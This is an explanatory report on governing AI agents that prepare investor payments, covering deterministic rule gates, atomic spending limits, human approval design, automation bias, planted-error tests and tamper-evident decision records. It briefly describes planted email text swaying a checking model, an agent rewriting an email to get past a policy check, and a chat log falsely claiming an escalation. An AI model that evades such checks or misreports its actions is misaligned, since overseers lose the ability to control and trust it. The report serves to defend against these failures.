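Here *A* is the agent's identity, *P*<sub>i</sub> the steps it has taken so far in this task, *s*\* the step it proposes, and Σ the facts that all agents share. The result is the probability that the proposed step breaks rule *j*, which is 0 or 1 for most practical rules. The gate can keep a few values and update them after every step, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole history.

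For a transfer agent, those values would include the seven-day total, the date the investor's phone number last changed, and the number the clerk called. The gate can reject a confirmation if the clerk called a number that had changed within the past 30 days. Σ has to include the phone number's history because changing the number is a separate task, perhaps for another agent, and doesn't appear among the steps that lead to a payment.

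The framework then combines all the rules into a single score:

*v* = 1 − ∏ (1 − π<sub>j</sub>)

This works badly for payments if the rules return values between 0 and 1. Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a score of 0.65, which may stop a payment that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and add that the scores in their reference implementation measure severity, not probability. Rules that return only 0 or 1 are enough for the gate, because the score is then 1 whenever the payment fails at least one rule.

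### Why checking and updating must be one operation

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a failure called stale authorisation, in which a system allows an action using a total that another action has since changed. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for only 50. When the calling program looked up the total and passed it to Cedar, about 81 transfers went through on average, because Cedar applied the rule correctly but to an outdated total. When the prototype kept the total locked from the check until the transfer was complete, exactly 50 went through.

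For a total *S*, a limit *L* and a new payment *a*, the gate has to calculate:

*S*<sub>new</sub> = *S* + *a* if *S* + *a* ≤ *L*, and otherwise *S*

The system must read *S*, compare it with the limit and store the new value as one indivisible operation, so that no other payment can read the old total in between. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reports the same problem in agents' spending on AI models. Agents overspent in all 30 trials when their shared counter had no lock, and in none when it was properly locked.

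Kaptein and colleagues accept slightly outdated shared values for most rules. That is reasonable for the date a phone number changed, if the change was days ago, but not for a total that two payments may increase within the same second.

A limit built into a vendor's product may hold only for the total the product itself tracks. Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing process, without a language model, using Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit never exceeded its own daily cost limit. But it checked team budgets and stock before the purchase reached the database, and in every run one team's budget and one item's stock exceeded their limits. A transfer agent should ask its vendor which totals the limit covers and whether they can change between the check and the payment.

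If payments awaiting approval don't count towards the total, other payments may use up the remaining room in the meantime, and an approval that was sufficient on Friday may no longer be enough on Monday. The gate would catch this by repeating its checks, but the approvers would have wasted their time. In Peng and Wu's test with competing requests, checking again caused every pending approval to fail, while reserving the amount in advance preserved them all. Reservations slowed other work under heavy load, but a transfer agent with 10,000 payments in an eight-hour day handles only about one every three seconds and would hardly notice the delay.

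The gate should therefore count a payment toward the limit as soon as it holds the payment for approval, and subtract the amount if someone refuses it. If the amount weren't subtracted, a thief's rejected request for €90,000 would push the investor's genuine requests over the limit for the rest of the week. Reserving the amount this way also helps when nobody knows whether a payment went out. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under resource limits, counts the full reserved amount as used if the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement. A transfer agent that loses its connection to the bank can likewise count the full payment until the bank answers.

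### Why a second model shouldn't make the decision

Instead of writing rules, a firm could give the register to a second language model and ask whether each payment complies. The model would handle vague wording and unforeseen cases, but it might give different answers for the same payment on different days, and a sentence in the investor's email could influence it. Cedar always gives the same decision for the same request, data and rules. Kaptein and colleagues insist on this property because without it an auditor couldn't reproduce a decision from the recorded inputs.

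Models are also less reliable than code at arithmetic. In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) tested whether investment advice from AI could be carried out, before asking whether it would earn money. In their scenarios, a broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of $1,000 in an order, so one order of $900 costs $2.50, but two orders of $450 cost $5. They used ordinary code to check the advice, which was invalid if it split an order in a way that raised the fee, placed an order below $250, spent more cash than the investor had or broke one of several other fixed rules.

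GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each answered 24 deliberately difficult scenarios three times under each of three prompts.

| What the prompt contained | Valid answers, GPT-5.5 | Valid answers, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario only | 60% | 53% |
| The scenario and the rules in prose | 58% | 57% |
| The scenario and the fee arithmetic, already worked out | 100% | 99% |

Barbieri and colleagues conclude that most failures were errors of computation, not judgement. That fits GPT-5.5, whose invalid answers to the first prompt all broke the fee rule or the minimum order size. It fits Opus 4.8 less well, because that model gave no amounts in 30 of its 72 runs with the same prompt, which could be caution rather than miscalculation. The researchers chose amounts close to the fee steps, so the figures don't show how often the models fail on ordinary requests.

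The middle row is the most useful for someone building a gate. Stating the rules in words made almost no difference, while having code do the arithmetic fixed nearly all the problems. The models in this study made proposals rather than checking them, but a model that checks payments against a seven-day total also has to do arithmetic.

A second model's agreement is weak evidence that a proposal is allowed. In another part of the study, the researchers built a program that matched the reference advice closely but split its orders. It scored 0.94 for agreement over 120 scenarios but broke a rule in 42% of its runs. Because they designed it to fail this way, the result shows only that advice can agree with a reference and still be invalid.

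### Letting a model ask for a hold

Some conditions need a model to check them. For example, comparing fields cannot establish whether a letter is a complaint. A search for the word "complaint" misses complaints that don't use the word and flags letters from investors who say they have no complaints. A language model will probably do better with both kinds of letter, so a firm that banned models from all its controls would make some of those controls worse.

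The gate can use the model's answer only to make a result stricter. Suppose the results run from lenient to strict as allow, hold, refuse. The model may answer either "no objection" or "hold", and the gate takes the stricter of the model's answer and the result of the fixed rules. The model can then change an allow to a hold, but it can't change any other result. If a sentence planted in an email causes the model to answer "no objection", the fixed rules still apply.

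This protects payments better than it protects letters. When the model misses a complaint, the letter goes to the AI agent that answers routine questions, and an employee may never read it. The firm can add a fixed trigger for staff review, such as a third message about the same payment within 30 days, and have staff read a random sample of the letters that the model classified as routine.

The decision can still be reproducible if the gate stores the model's answer and version, and the rule reads the stored answer. The rule will then give the same result each time, even though the model might give a different answer if run again.

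### Who may change the rules

A thief or a manager with an impatient client may try to get a rule changed if they can't get past it. The AI agents that prepare instructions should have no write access to the rules, or to the settings and code that supply the facts the rules use. An AI may draft a new rule as the maker, but a person has to approve it. *AutoCedar* describes a system in which agents write Cedar rules with the help of a verifier.

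Compliance staff can manage much of this without programming. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of templates in which staff set only values such as an amount or a number of days. Keeping the rules separate from the payment software also makes changes easier to review. Peng and Wu made five changes to a spending policy kept this way, which affected 18 lines of rules and four lines of trusted code. When the policy was built into the trusted code, the same changes affected 22 lines of that code. Line counts are a crude measure, but many compliance officers could learn to read the rule above, while few could review the software that sends payments.

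A second person should approve any loosening, meaning any change that gives at least one request a more lenient result than before. Lowering the limit from €100,000 to €80,000 but exempting pension funds is a loosening. Adding a new permission without changing any existing rule is also a loosening, because Cedar needs only one permission to allow a payment.

Reviewers will struggle to find every request that the new rules allow and the old ones deny just by reading the rules. Cedar has a tool that translates rules into logical formulas and can prove that two sets of rules always give the same answer, which is useful for checking a tidy-up that is meant to change nothing. The same technique could in principle search for newly allowed requests. But it examines only the rules, so it would miss a change to the code that calculates the seven-day total that made it ignore certain payments, or the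 addition of a friend to the list of approvers. Those changes need review by a second person too.

### Tests, versions and emergencies

Each rule needs test cases on both sides of every limit. Those for the sample rule with the seven-day total might include the cases below. Unless otherwise stated, the bank details are old and there have been no other recent payments.

| Test case | Expected result |
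|---|---|
| €100,000.00, no approvals | Allow |
| €100,000.01, no approvals | Hold |
| €500, bank details changed 30 days ago, no confirmation | Hold |
| €180,000, the same person entered as both approvers | Hold |
| €500, date of the last change missing | Hold |
| Third payment of €40,000 within seven days, no approvals | Hold |
| Two payments of €60,000 at the same moment, no approvals | Allow one, hold the other |
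| €500, blocked account, two approvals | Refuse |

Staff can then run last month's instructions through the old and new versions and review every case where the results differ. Kaptein and colleagues also recommend a period in which the system calculates and logs the new rules' results without acting on them. If the change loosens a rule, the old version stays in force during this period. The log then shows which payments would have gone out unreviewed, but not what thieves will request once they learn about the new limit.

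Every release of the rules needs a version number, and the gate should record which version it applied. If the gate holds a payment on Friday under version 7 and someone approves the payment on Monday, after version 8 has taken effect, the gate should apply version 8. If version 8 is stricter, the approver may need a colleague to sign as well, but the firm presumably had a reason for tightening the rule.

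Going back to an earlier version of the rules is also a change. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recording system for AI agents that checks every route into production except a return to a version that has been in production before. This exemption is convenient when a release breaks something, but it is risky for payment rules, because if version 8 closed a gap that thieves were using, returning to version 7 reopens it.

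In an emergency, one person on duty should be able to tighten the rules alone, for instance by holding all payments to a suspicious bank, and a colleague can review the decision the next day. A needless hold inconveniences investors, but the firm can lift it.

Loosening a rule still needs two people, even when the change is urgent. Suppose one bank takes over another and gives 3,000 investors new account numbers. The 30-day rule would hold every payment to them, and a clerk couldn't call them all in a morning. The firm could write an exception that covers only the pairs of old and new numbers on a list obtained directly from the bank, with an expiry date written into the rule. This would take longer than switching off the 30-day rule for a week, but the rule would still hold payments to any other account changed that month, including those changed by thieves.

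### When approval delays a change

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe the possible drawbacks of such approval in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*. They used AI agents to check the identities of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The agents looked up the compliance team's policies in a document store, and a person had to approve each new version of a policy before the agents could use it.

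The compliance team then dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new document arrived automatically but had to wait for approval, so the agents kept demanding the check from people who no longer needed it. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues don't report how long the delay lasted or how many applicants it affected. Their account is also inconsistent, since one passage says the approval step caused the failure and another says it was introduced afterward as the remedy. The account is therefore better evidence that agents can fall behind a policy change than of why they did so in this case.

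The change loosened the rules, so the delay erred on the side of caution, though it caused applicants extra trouble and, according to the paper, may have breached consumer protection law. If the compliance team had been adding a check instead, the same delay would have left a known weakness open while everyone assumed it was closed. This is a good reason to let changes that tighten the rules take effect before the second person has reviewed them.

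Guda and colleagues suggest that when a new version has arrived but nobody has approved it, the system should send the affected cases to a person instead of applying the old version. This gives staff more work, especially if approval is slow, but the growing queue makes the delay hard to overlook. Rules written as code make this easier because the gate can run both versions and hold only the instructions on which they disagree. With a policy written in prose, someone first has to work out which applicants the new wording affects.

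## Making the sign-off a real decision

When the gate holds the €180,000 payment, a person has to decide whether to release it. Software can prove that an authorised employee pressed the button and that the payment matches the details on the screen, but not that the employee thought about the case. It can still make careful thought easier and measure how often reviewers miss an error.

### Who signed, and what they saw

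EU payment law is a good model for identity and content. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), as consolidated in September 2023, sets out how banks and other payment providers authenticate customers who pay online. The customer needs at least two independent elements from three categories: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone or hardware key) and something they are (a fingerprint). These produce a code that the provider accepts only once.

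For payments, the regulation adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code works only for that amount and payee. The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering.

These rules bind the transfer agent's bank and don't cover approvals inside the transfer agent, but the transfer agent can copy them. An approver would confirm each instruction with a hardware key and a PIN, so a colleague who finds an unlocked computer couldn't approve anything. The gate should build the approval screen from the instruction's fields, including the full account number. If the AI writes the screen text, the approver may read "redemption to the investor's usual account" and sign for a different one.

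Batching weakens the link between an approval and the individual payments. The regulation ties a batch's code to the total amount and the specified payees, and one file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question put to the European Banking Authority. If a batch pays €180,000 to one investor and €1,800 to another, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees. The firm should therefore tie the approval to every line and have people approve held payments one by one before they join the batch.

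The gate also needs a list of who may sign which kind of instruction, for which funds, up to what amount and until what date. It should check the list at the moment of signing, so that an employee who left the payments team on Thursday can't approve a payment on Friday. The list should include deputies before anyone goes on holiday, because otherwise people lend each other their keys.

Approvers should also be independent of whoever configured the AI. An employee who wrote the agent's prompt could have shaped the proposal they are approving, and even an honest employee has an interest in the agent appearing to work well. If the gate can read the log of changes to the agent's settings, it can exclude anyone who made one in the past six months, but it can't detect that an approver's bonus depends on how much work the firm automates.

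### When the maker is an AI

The sample rule for redemptions requires that neither approver prepared the payment. If an AI agent prepared it, every employee meets that condition, including a clerk who gave the agent a forged letter. The gate should therefore record who started the agent's task or supplied its documents, and treat that person as a maker too.

Replacing the maker with an AI agent also means that only one person, the approver, reads the investor's letter. Two clerks read it under the old procedure. The firm then needs either a second approver or evidence that the agent reads letters at least as well as a clerk.

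A second AI can find some errors. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), an AI judge rejected 9 of 40 test cases that the automated checks had accepted, for faults such as invented feature names. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from the same family as the model it assessed, and according to the paper, a shared bias remains possible.

A checker that sees the first AI's conclusion may also repeat it. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) gave AI auditors suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Correct suggestions improved the results of two mid-tier models by 26 to 41 percentage points. When the suggestion was wrong, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did 1.5 to 30 points worse, although two of the four declines could have been due to chance.

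Requiring an AI reviewer to write more doesn't reliably improve its decisions. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) required AI reviewers to copy out the key figure for the alternative they recommended. Across 288 cases, one model's exactly optimal answers fell from 23 to 17, while another's rose from 24 to 34.

A second AI may request a hold, but its approval shouldn't count as one of the two required, because nobody can hold it responsible for a bad approval. Its approval also doesn't provide meaningful human involvement where the law requires it.

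### How often people approve a machine's mistakes

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's suggestions, in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they also found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to deal with.

In 2022 Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 government policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Using this kind of evidence, he argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, so it lends legitimacy to flawed systems. He wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

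*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the transfer agent's situation. Eighty unpaid volunteers were asked to approve or deny actions by an AI agent doing office work. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the actions broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only totals, but the agent attaches a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the reviewer has to know where the file came from to catch the violation.

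| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

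Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising that information brought a further gain, but this may be due to chance. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. A transfer agent can still apply the idea easily. Ordinary code could add a line such as "Two other investors added this account this month", which no approver would find by reading one file. But a reviewer can't weigh a connection the software doesn't detect. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

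Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. They had no training and nothing at stake, so trained staff should do better, but will probably still miss some.

Experiments on finance professionals who review a language model's output are still scarce. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two such experiments with auditors but have no results yet. The closest financial evidence concerns ordinary investors. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds. Both tracked the same index, but one always had lower total fees (University of Bayreuth, 2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse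 fund, the share fell by almost 30 points, even though participants could have caught the bad advice by adding up the fees.

People may also feel more confident after taking advice from an AI. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, described by Evidence Investor, participants accepted an AI assistant's wrong answers 73.2% of the time. Those with access to the assistant were 11.7 points more confident than those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. An approver's belief that they checked carefully is therefore poor evidence that they did.

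The direction of the error can matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. A randomly assigned label attributed the mark to a colleague or an AI. The exercise listed which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark. When the student deserved 8, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the label named an AI rather than a colleague. The 22% is a regression estimate, and the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the student deserved 2, the label made no clear difference.

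If onboarding staff behave like these teachers, they will correct an AI's unjustified refusals less often than its unjustified acceptances. The firm would rarely learn that a refusal was unjustified, because most refused applicants go elsewhere.

Professionals doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Experts can still be swayed, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before seeing an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

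Reviewers can also ignore AI output that is correct. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Extra information about the patient did help. Training that only teaches staff to distrust the AI could therefore make their decisions worse.

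### When a reviewer adds something

The best evidence that review can improve outcomes comes from lending. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI system, which wasn't a language model, recommended whether to lend and on what terms. One of 24 loan officers then interviewed the applicant for about half an hour, made the decision and wrote down the reasons. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, 8.6% more than the 12,109 yuan it would have earned, by the study's estimate, under the AI's terms.

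Despite the average gain, the officers made many bad decisions, reducing the value of about 43% of the loans. They added more value when they recorded facts the AI lacked, such as support from the borrower's family or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less at peak hours, around public holidays and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. The profit under the AI's terms is an estimate, so these patterns are more informative than the exact gain.

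*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan evaluations. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Frequent disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Seeing the factors hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed, but it helped them pick the right cases, typically those where the factors contradicted each other. Evaluators who saw the factors wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones.

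A language model's rationale is less useful for this purpose than a scoring model's factors. The factors come from the scoring model's calculation, whereas a language model can write a fluent and consistent explanation for a payment to the wrong account. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The approval screen should therefore open the supporting page of the investor's letter next to each claim in the rationale.

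In the lending study, the officers had information that the AI lacked. At the transfer agent, the clerk who calls the investor also gets such information. An approver who sees only what the AI saw can catch a misread amount but has little chance of catching a well-made forgery.

### Four ways to design the review

The approver reads the investor's letter and enters the amount and the last four digits of the account before seeing the AI's instruction. The software then compares these entries with the instruction. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier work showing that people over-rely less on a recommendation when asked to decide before seeing it. The screen should also hide the AI's confidence score until the approver has decided. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction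 was confident. This method takes the most time per case, so it suits large payments and recently changed accounts.

In the Chinese lending study, longer comments from loan officers went with larger gains, though this may be partly because officers who had learned more had more to write. A required reason is more useful if it includes a specific fact, such as which number the clerk called and who answered, because staff soon fill an empty text box with "checked, OK". Approving and refusing should take equal effort, because requiring a paragraph to refuse but only one click to approve pushes staff towards approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

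In a sample of perhaps one case in 20, the reviewer decides without ever seeing the AI's proposal, and the firm then compares the two answers. This is especially useful where the answer depends on judgement, such as whether a source of wealth is believable. A disagreement doesn't show which answer was right, so another person has to settle it.

Rotating reviewers at random stops a dishonest employee from waiting for an accomplice's payment to arrive. It also limits favouritism, which the lending data suggest is a real problem because officers added less value when they came from the borrower's home town. But rotation probably does little about automation bias, since a new reviewer sees the same screen and is just as tempted to click. It also wastes what a colleague already knows about an investor's long-running complaint.

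A transfer agent could start with required facts and random assignment, because both cost little. When a payment needs two approvals, the second approver should decide before seeing the first approver's decision.

### Four hundred approvals a day

None of these designs works unless the people approving cases have enough time. If four people split 400 approvals a day and each has 6.5 working hours for them, each person has 390 minutes for 100 cases. That is 3.9 minutes per case, and on an ordinary day it could easily be less.

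| Situation | Minutes per case |
|---|---|
| All four people at work, cases spread evenly | 3.9 |
| One person absent | 2.9 |
| 20 of each person's 100 cases need a six-minute phone call | 2.7, plus the calls |
| 240 cases arrive in the last two hours before the bank's deadline | 2.0 for those cases |

The earlier calculation of when review is worthwhile assumed nine minutes per review. At that pace, four people can review 173 cases a day, and 400 cases a day would need ten people. A firm that gives four people 400 cases a day has in effect chosen a quicker and probably worse review, even if its written procedure still describes a careful one.

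*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from users of AI agents on personal computers, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some users turned on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The transfer agent's staff can't turn off the gate, but they can get nearly the same result by clicking "approve" without reading.

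The software can stop assigning cases to someone who has reached a daily limit, and warn the manager when the queue grows. It can also report decisions made too quickly for the approver to have read the file, such as a 12-page file approved in four seconds. A longer time is weaker evidence of review, because the approver may have been doing something else. For the same reason, making approvers wait before the button works doesn't ensure that they read the file.

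If the review queue is regularly too long, the firm can hire more people or send fewer cases to it. Raising the review threshold for payments to long-standing accounts is safer than rushing the review of payments to recently changed accounts.

### Measuring vigilance with planted errors

To measure how many errors its reviewers catch, a firm can insert invented instructions with known faults into the queue, such as an account number that differs by one digit from the one in the investor's letter. Reviewers know that the firm does this, but not when. The gate keeps a list of these cases and never issues a token for one, so no money moves even if somebody approves it.

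Suppose reviewers catch 41 of 50 planted errors, or 82%. With so few cases, luck has a large influence on the result. If *d* is the share caught, *n* the number planted and *z* equals 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

(*d* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval runs from about 69% to 90%. This is precise enough to set the amount above which review pays. That amount was €15,000 in the earlier example, which assumed that reviewers catch 80%. It would be about €17,400 if they caught 69% and €13,300 if they caught 90%.

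The same test is a poor measure of individuals. If someone catches 10 of 12 planted errors, the interval for their catch rate runs from 55% to 95%, so ranking four colleagues on such results would mostly reflect luck. If the team catches the same 82% of 200 planted errors, its interval narrows to between 76% and 87%.

A fair test uses errors that the reviewer could have found. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, the evidence always includes the excerpt that reveals the planted error, so missing information can't explain a missed error. A transfer agent should also give reviewers the evidence that reveals each planted error. It should include errors that the AI's summary omits or plays down, since obvious typing errors would make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are.

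Planting errors also affects the catch rate it is meant to measure. Over 20 working days, the four reviewers see 8,000 cases. If 0.2% of real instructions are wrong, that includes 16 real errors, and adding 50 planted ones would make errors about four times as common as usual. Reviewers who see more errors may become more alert, which is welcome, but the measured rate would then be higher than in a month without planting. If reviewers lose their bonus for missing a planted error, they may start refusing anything unusual. The firm should therefore also include some odd-looking but correct instructions and count how many are refused.

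### Why a low refusal rate proves little

Reviewers might refuse only 13 of those 8,000 cases. Managers may take this as proof that the AI is good, while a supervisor may suspect that nobody is reading, and the number is consistent with both explanations.

| | Good AI, careful reviewers | Worse AI, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions | 16 (0.2%) | 64 (0.8%) |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 20% |
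| Refusals | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong payments released | 3 | 51 |

Planted errors help a firm tell whether its reviewers catch most errors or miss many. If reviewers catch 82% of the planted errors, and real errors are about as hard to find, 13 justified refusals suggest about 16 real errors, of which three went through. If reviewers catch only 20%, the same 13 refusals should worry the firm, because they suggest about 65 real errors, of which about 52 went through.

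A rise in refusals is just as hard to interpret. The AI may have got worse after an update, the reviewers may have become more careful, or they may have stopped trusting the AI. The FSB draft suggests investigating unusual patterns of overriding and using performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions. A target for the refusal rate would undermine that quality, because reviewers required to refuse 2% of cases would do so whether or not that many should be refused.

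## Recording each decision so that it can be checked later

Planted errors measure how well reviewers work in general, but they can't settle a dispute about one payment. Six months after the €180,000 redemption, the investor may write that they never asked for the money and never spoke to a clerk. By then the clerk may have left, the vendor has probably replaced the model, and the register may show yet another bank account. Whoever investigates has to rely on the decision record, the stored account of what happened to that one instruction. It has to establish:

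- what the AI agent proposed
- which documents and facts the proposal and the gate's checks relied on
- which version of the rules the gate applied
- who approved or refused the instruction, and what they could see at the time
- what the payment system and the bank then did

Nian and colleagues show that if a record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the record whether the system followed the rule, however many other events it contains. For example, fifty log entries about the €180,000 payment don't help to check the two-approval rule if none of them identifies the approvers. The correct finding is then "undecidable", because a missing entry doesn't prove a violation either.

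### The fields of a decision record

The gate opens a record when an instruction arrives and adds to it until the bank has confirmed the outcome. The record for the hypothetical redemption might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | No. 4711, replaces no earlier instruction | Gate |
| Proposal | Pay €180,000.00 to the new account, with its full number | AI agent |
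| Maker | Redemptions agent, with its model and prompt versions. An incoming email started the task | Gate |
| Source documents | Hashes of the email and its attachment, and where the firm keeps them | Gate |
| Facts at 10:02 | Bank details changed two days ago, change unconfirmed, no other payments in seven days, account not blocked | Gate, from the register |
| Versions | Rules version 7, and the version of the gate's own software | Gate |
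| Result at 10:02 | Hold. Reason codes: recent bank change, two approvals missing | Gate |
| Phone call | 10:40, the number, how long it had been on file, who answered, new account confirmed | Clerk |
| Approvals | 10:40 and 11:15, each with the approver's identity, the hash they approved and the content of their screen | Gate, with a signature from each approver's hardware key |
| Result at 11:15 | Allow, and the facts from the second look-up | Gate |
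| Token | Its number, the hash of the instruction, expiry at 11:25 | Gate |
| Execution | 11:16, token valid, payment sent | Payment system |
| Outcome | Debit of €180,000.00, with the bank's reference | Bank |
| Model rationale | "Routine redemption. The investor has confirmed the new account." | AI agent |

The gate has to store the facts as they were when it made the decision. If the record only pointed to the register, an investigator reviewing a hold six months later would see that the bank details had changed six months ago. The hold would then look like a mistake, because the change would no longer be recent.

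The record should include failed attempts too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval for the second version. Someone who sees only the approved email can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the check. So if the clerk had corrected the redemption to €18,000, the new instruction should include the old one's number.

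The last column matters because a record is only as reliable as its writer. In a teaching example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), an agent, a permissions server and a mail gateway each log the same email. The finding that someone properly approved the email depends on all three logs agreeing about the recipient and the attachment. For the redemption, the gate, the payment system and the bank provide similarly independent records, as long as no single program writes all their entries.

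The hardest field to fill is what the approver was looking at. Devin (2026), in *Response To the Financial Stability Board Consultation On Sound Practices*, argues that an approval record alone shouldn't count as evidence that anyone tested the AI's output before relying on it. Devin responded in a personal capacity and works on this kind of evidence professionally, but the point is sound. "Approved, 11:15" would look the same whether the second employee read the letter or clicked through 40 cases in a row. Recording the screen content, the pages the approver opened and the facts they typed in helps distinguish the two, though no field can show what the approver understood.

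### Why a chat transcript isn't enough

Suppose the firm has kept only the agent's chat log, which contains the line "Bank details changed recently. I have escalated this payment for approval." The model could have generated that line even if the call to the gate had failed, so it doesn't show that an instruction reached the gate, that a person saw the instruction or that the payment was held.

A person's click in the chat window is only slightly better. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in the chat. The chat software logs the click, but the permissions server's complete log for the period contains no permission for that email, so the email broke the firm's policy, which requires one. The click shows only that somebody using that account confirmed something. Zhao quotes a draft internet standard on agents' identities,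 under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

A hold in the gate's record shows only that the gate issued no token at 10:02. The money may still have left, for instance because an employee released the payment in the bank's portal or an old script wrote it into the day's batch file. To show that no money moved, the firm needs the payment system's log and the statements for every account the payment could have come from. Both have to cover the whole period, since a gap in the statements could hide the payment.

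When an action is not carried out, the record should contain an explicit entry, such as "not paid as of 18:00, checked against bank statements", because an empty field could mean that nothing happened or that nobody looked. Gong and colleagues' UCL prototype had to fill 13 fields, including one for explicit non-execution.

### The reason code and the model's rationale

At 10:02 the gate returned two reason codes, one for the recent bank change and one for the missing approvals. Anyone who has the stored facts and version 7 of the rules can derive the same codes again.

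The model rationale in the table is just as clear: "Routine redemption. The investor has confirmed the new account." But the confirmation may be only a sentence in the email, which a thief could have written. The rationale is also more text from the same model, not a record of the calculation that led to the proposal. A planted instruction in the attachment might have determined the account number without appearing in the rationale. Gong and colleagues therefore keep both the rationale and the reason code, but treat only the reason code as the explanation of why the gate authorised or refused an instruction.

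The rationale is still worth storing. If the agent took the amount from the wrong page, the rationale may mention that page and help an engineer find the error faster. It should prompt engineers to check the evidence rather than replace it. Devin similarly asks the FSB to clarify that other evidence has to corroborate the reasoning traces that some models produce.

The reason code "Approval missing" explains why the gate held an application, but not why a compliance officer later disbelieved the applicant's account of their wealth. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the code may not satisfy a duty to explain the underlying decision. The officer has to write down the reasons for that decision when making it, because reasons reconstructed after a complaint will naturally be shaped to fit it.

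### Detecting later changes

In an ordinary database, an administrator can change "hold" to "allow" and leave no trace. Cryptographic methods can make such changes detectable, and all of them start with a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a record of any length into 32 bytes. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different records with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the recalculated hash matches the old one, the record is unchanged. This check fails if someone who can edit the record can also replace the old hash.

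A hash chain makes each record's hash depend on the one before. *aiAuthZ*, the gateway that runs outside the agent's machine, calculates it like this:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *i* ‖ *r*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the content of record *i* in a fixed format, *h*<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous record's hash, and ‖ means joining the parts together. Real hashes are 64 characters long when written out, so this example uses short invented ones:

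| No. | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, gate holds €180,000 payment | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 10:40, first approval by Clerk A | a41f | 7c09 |
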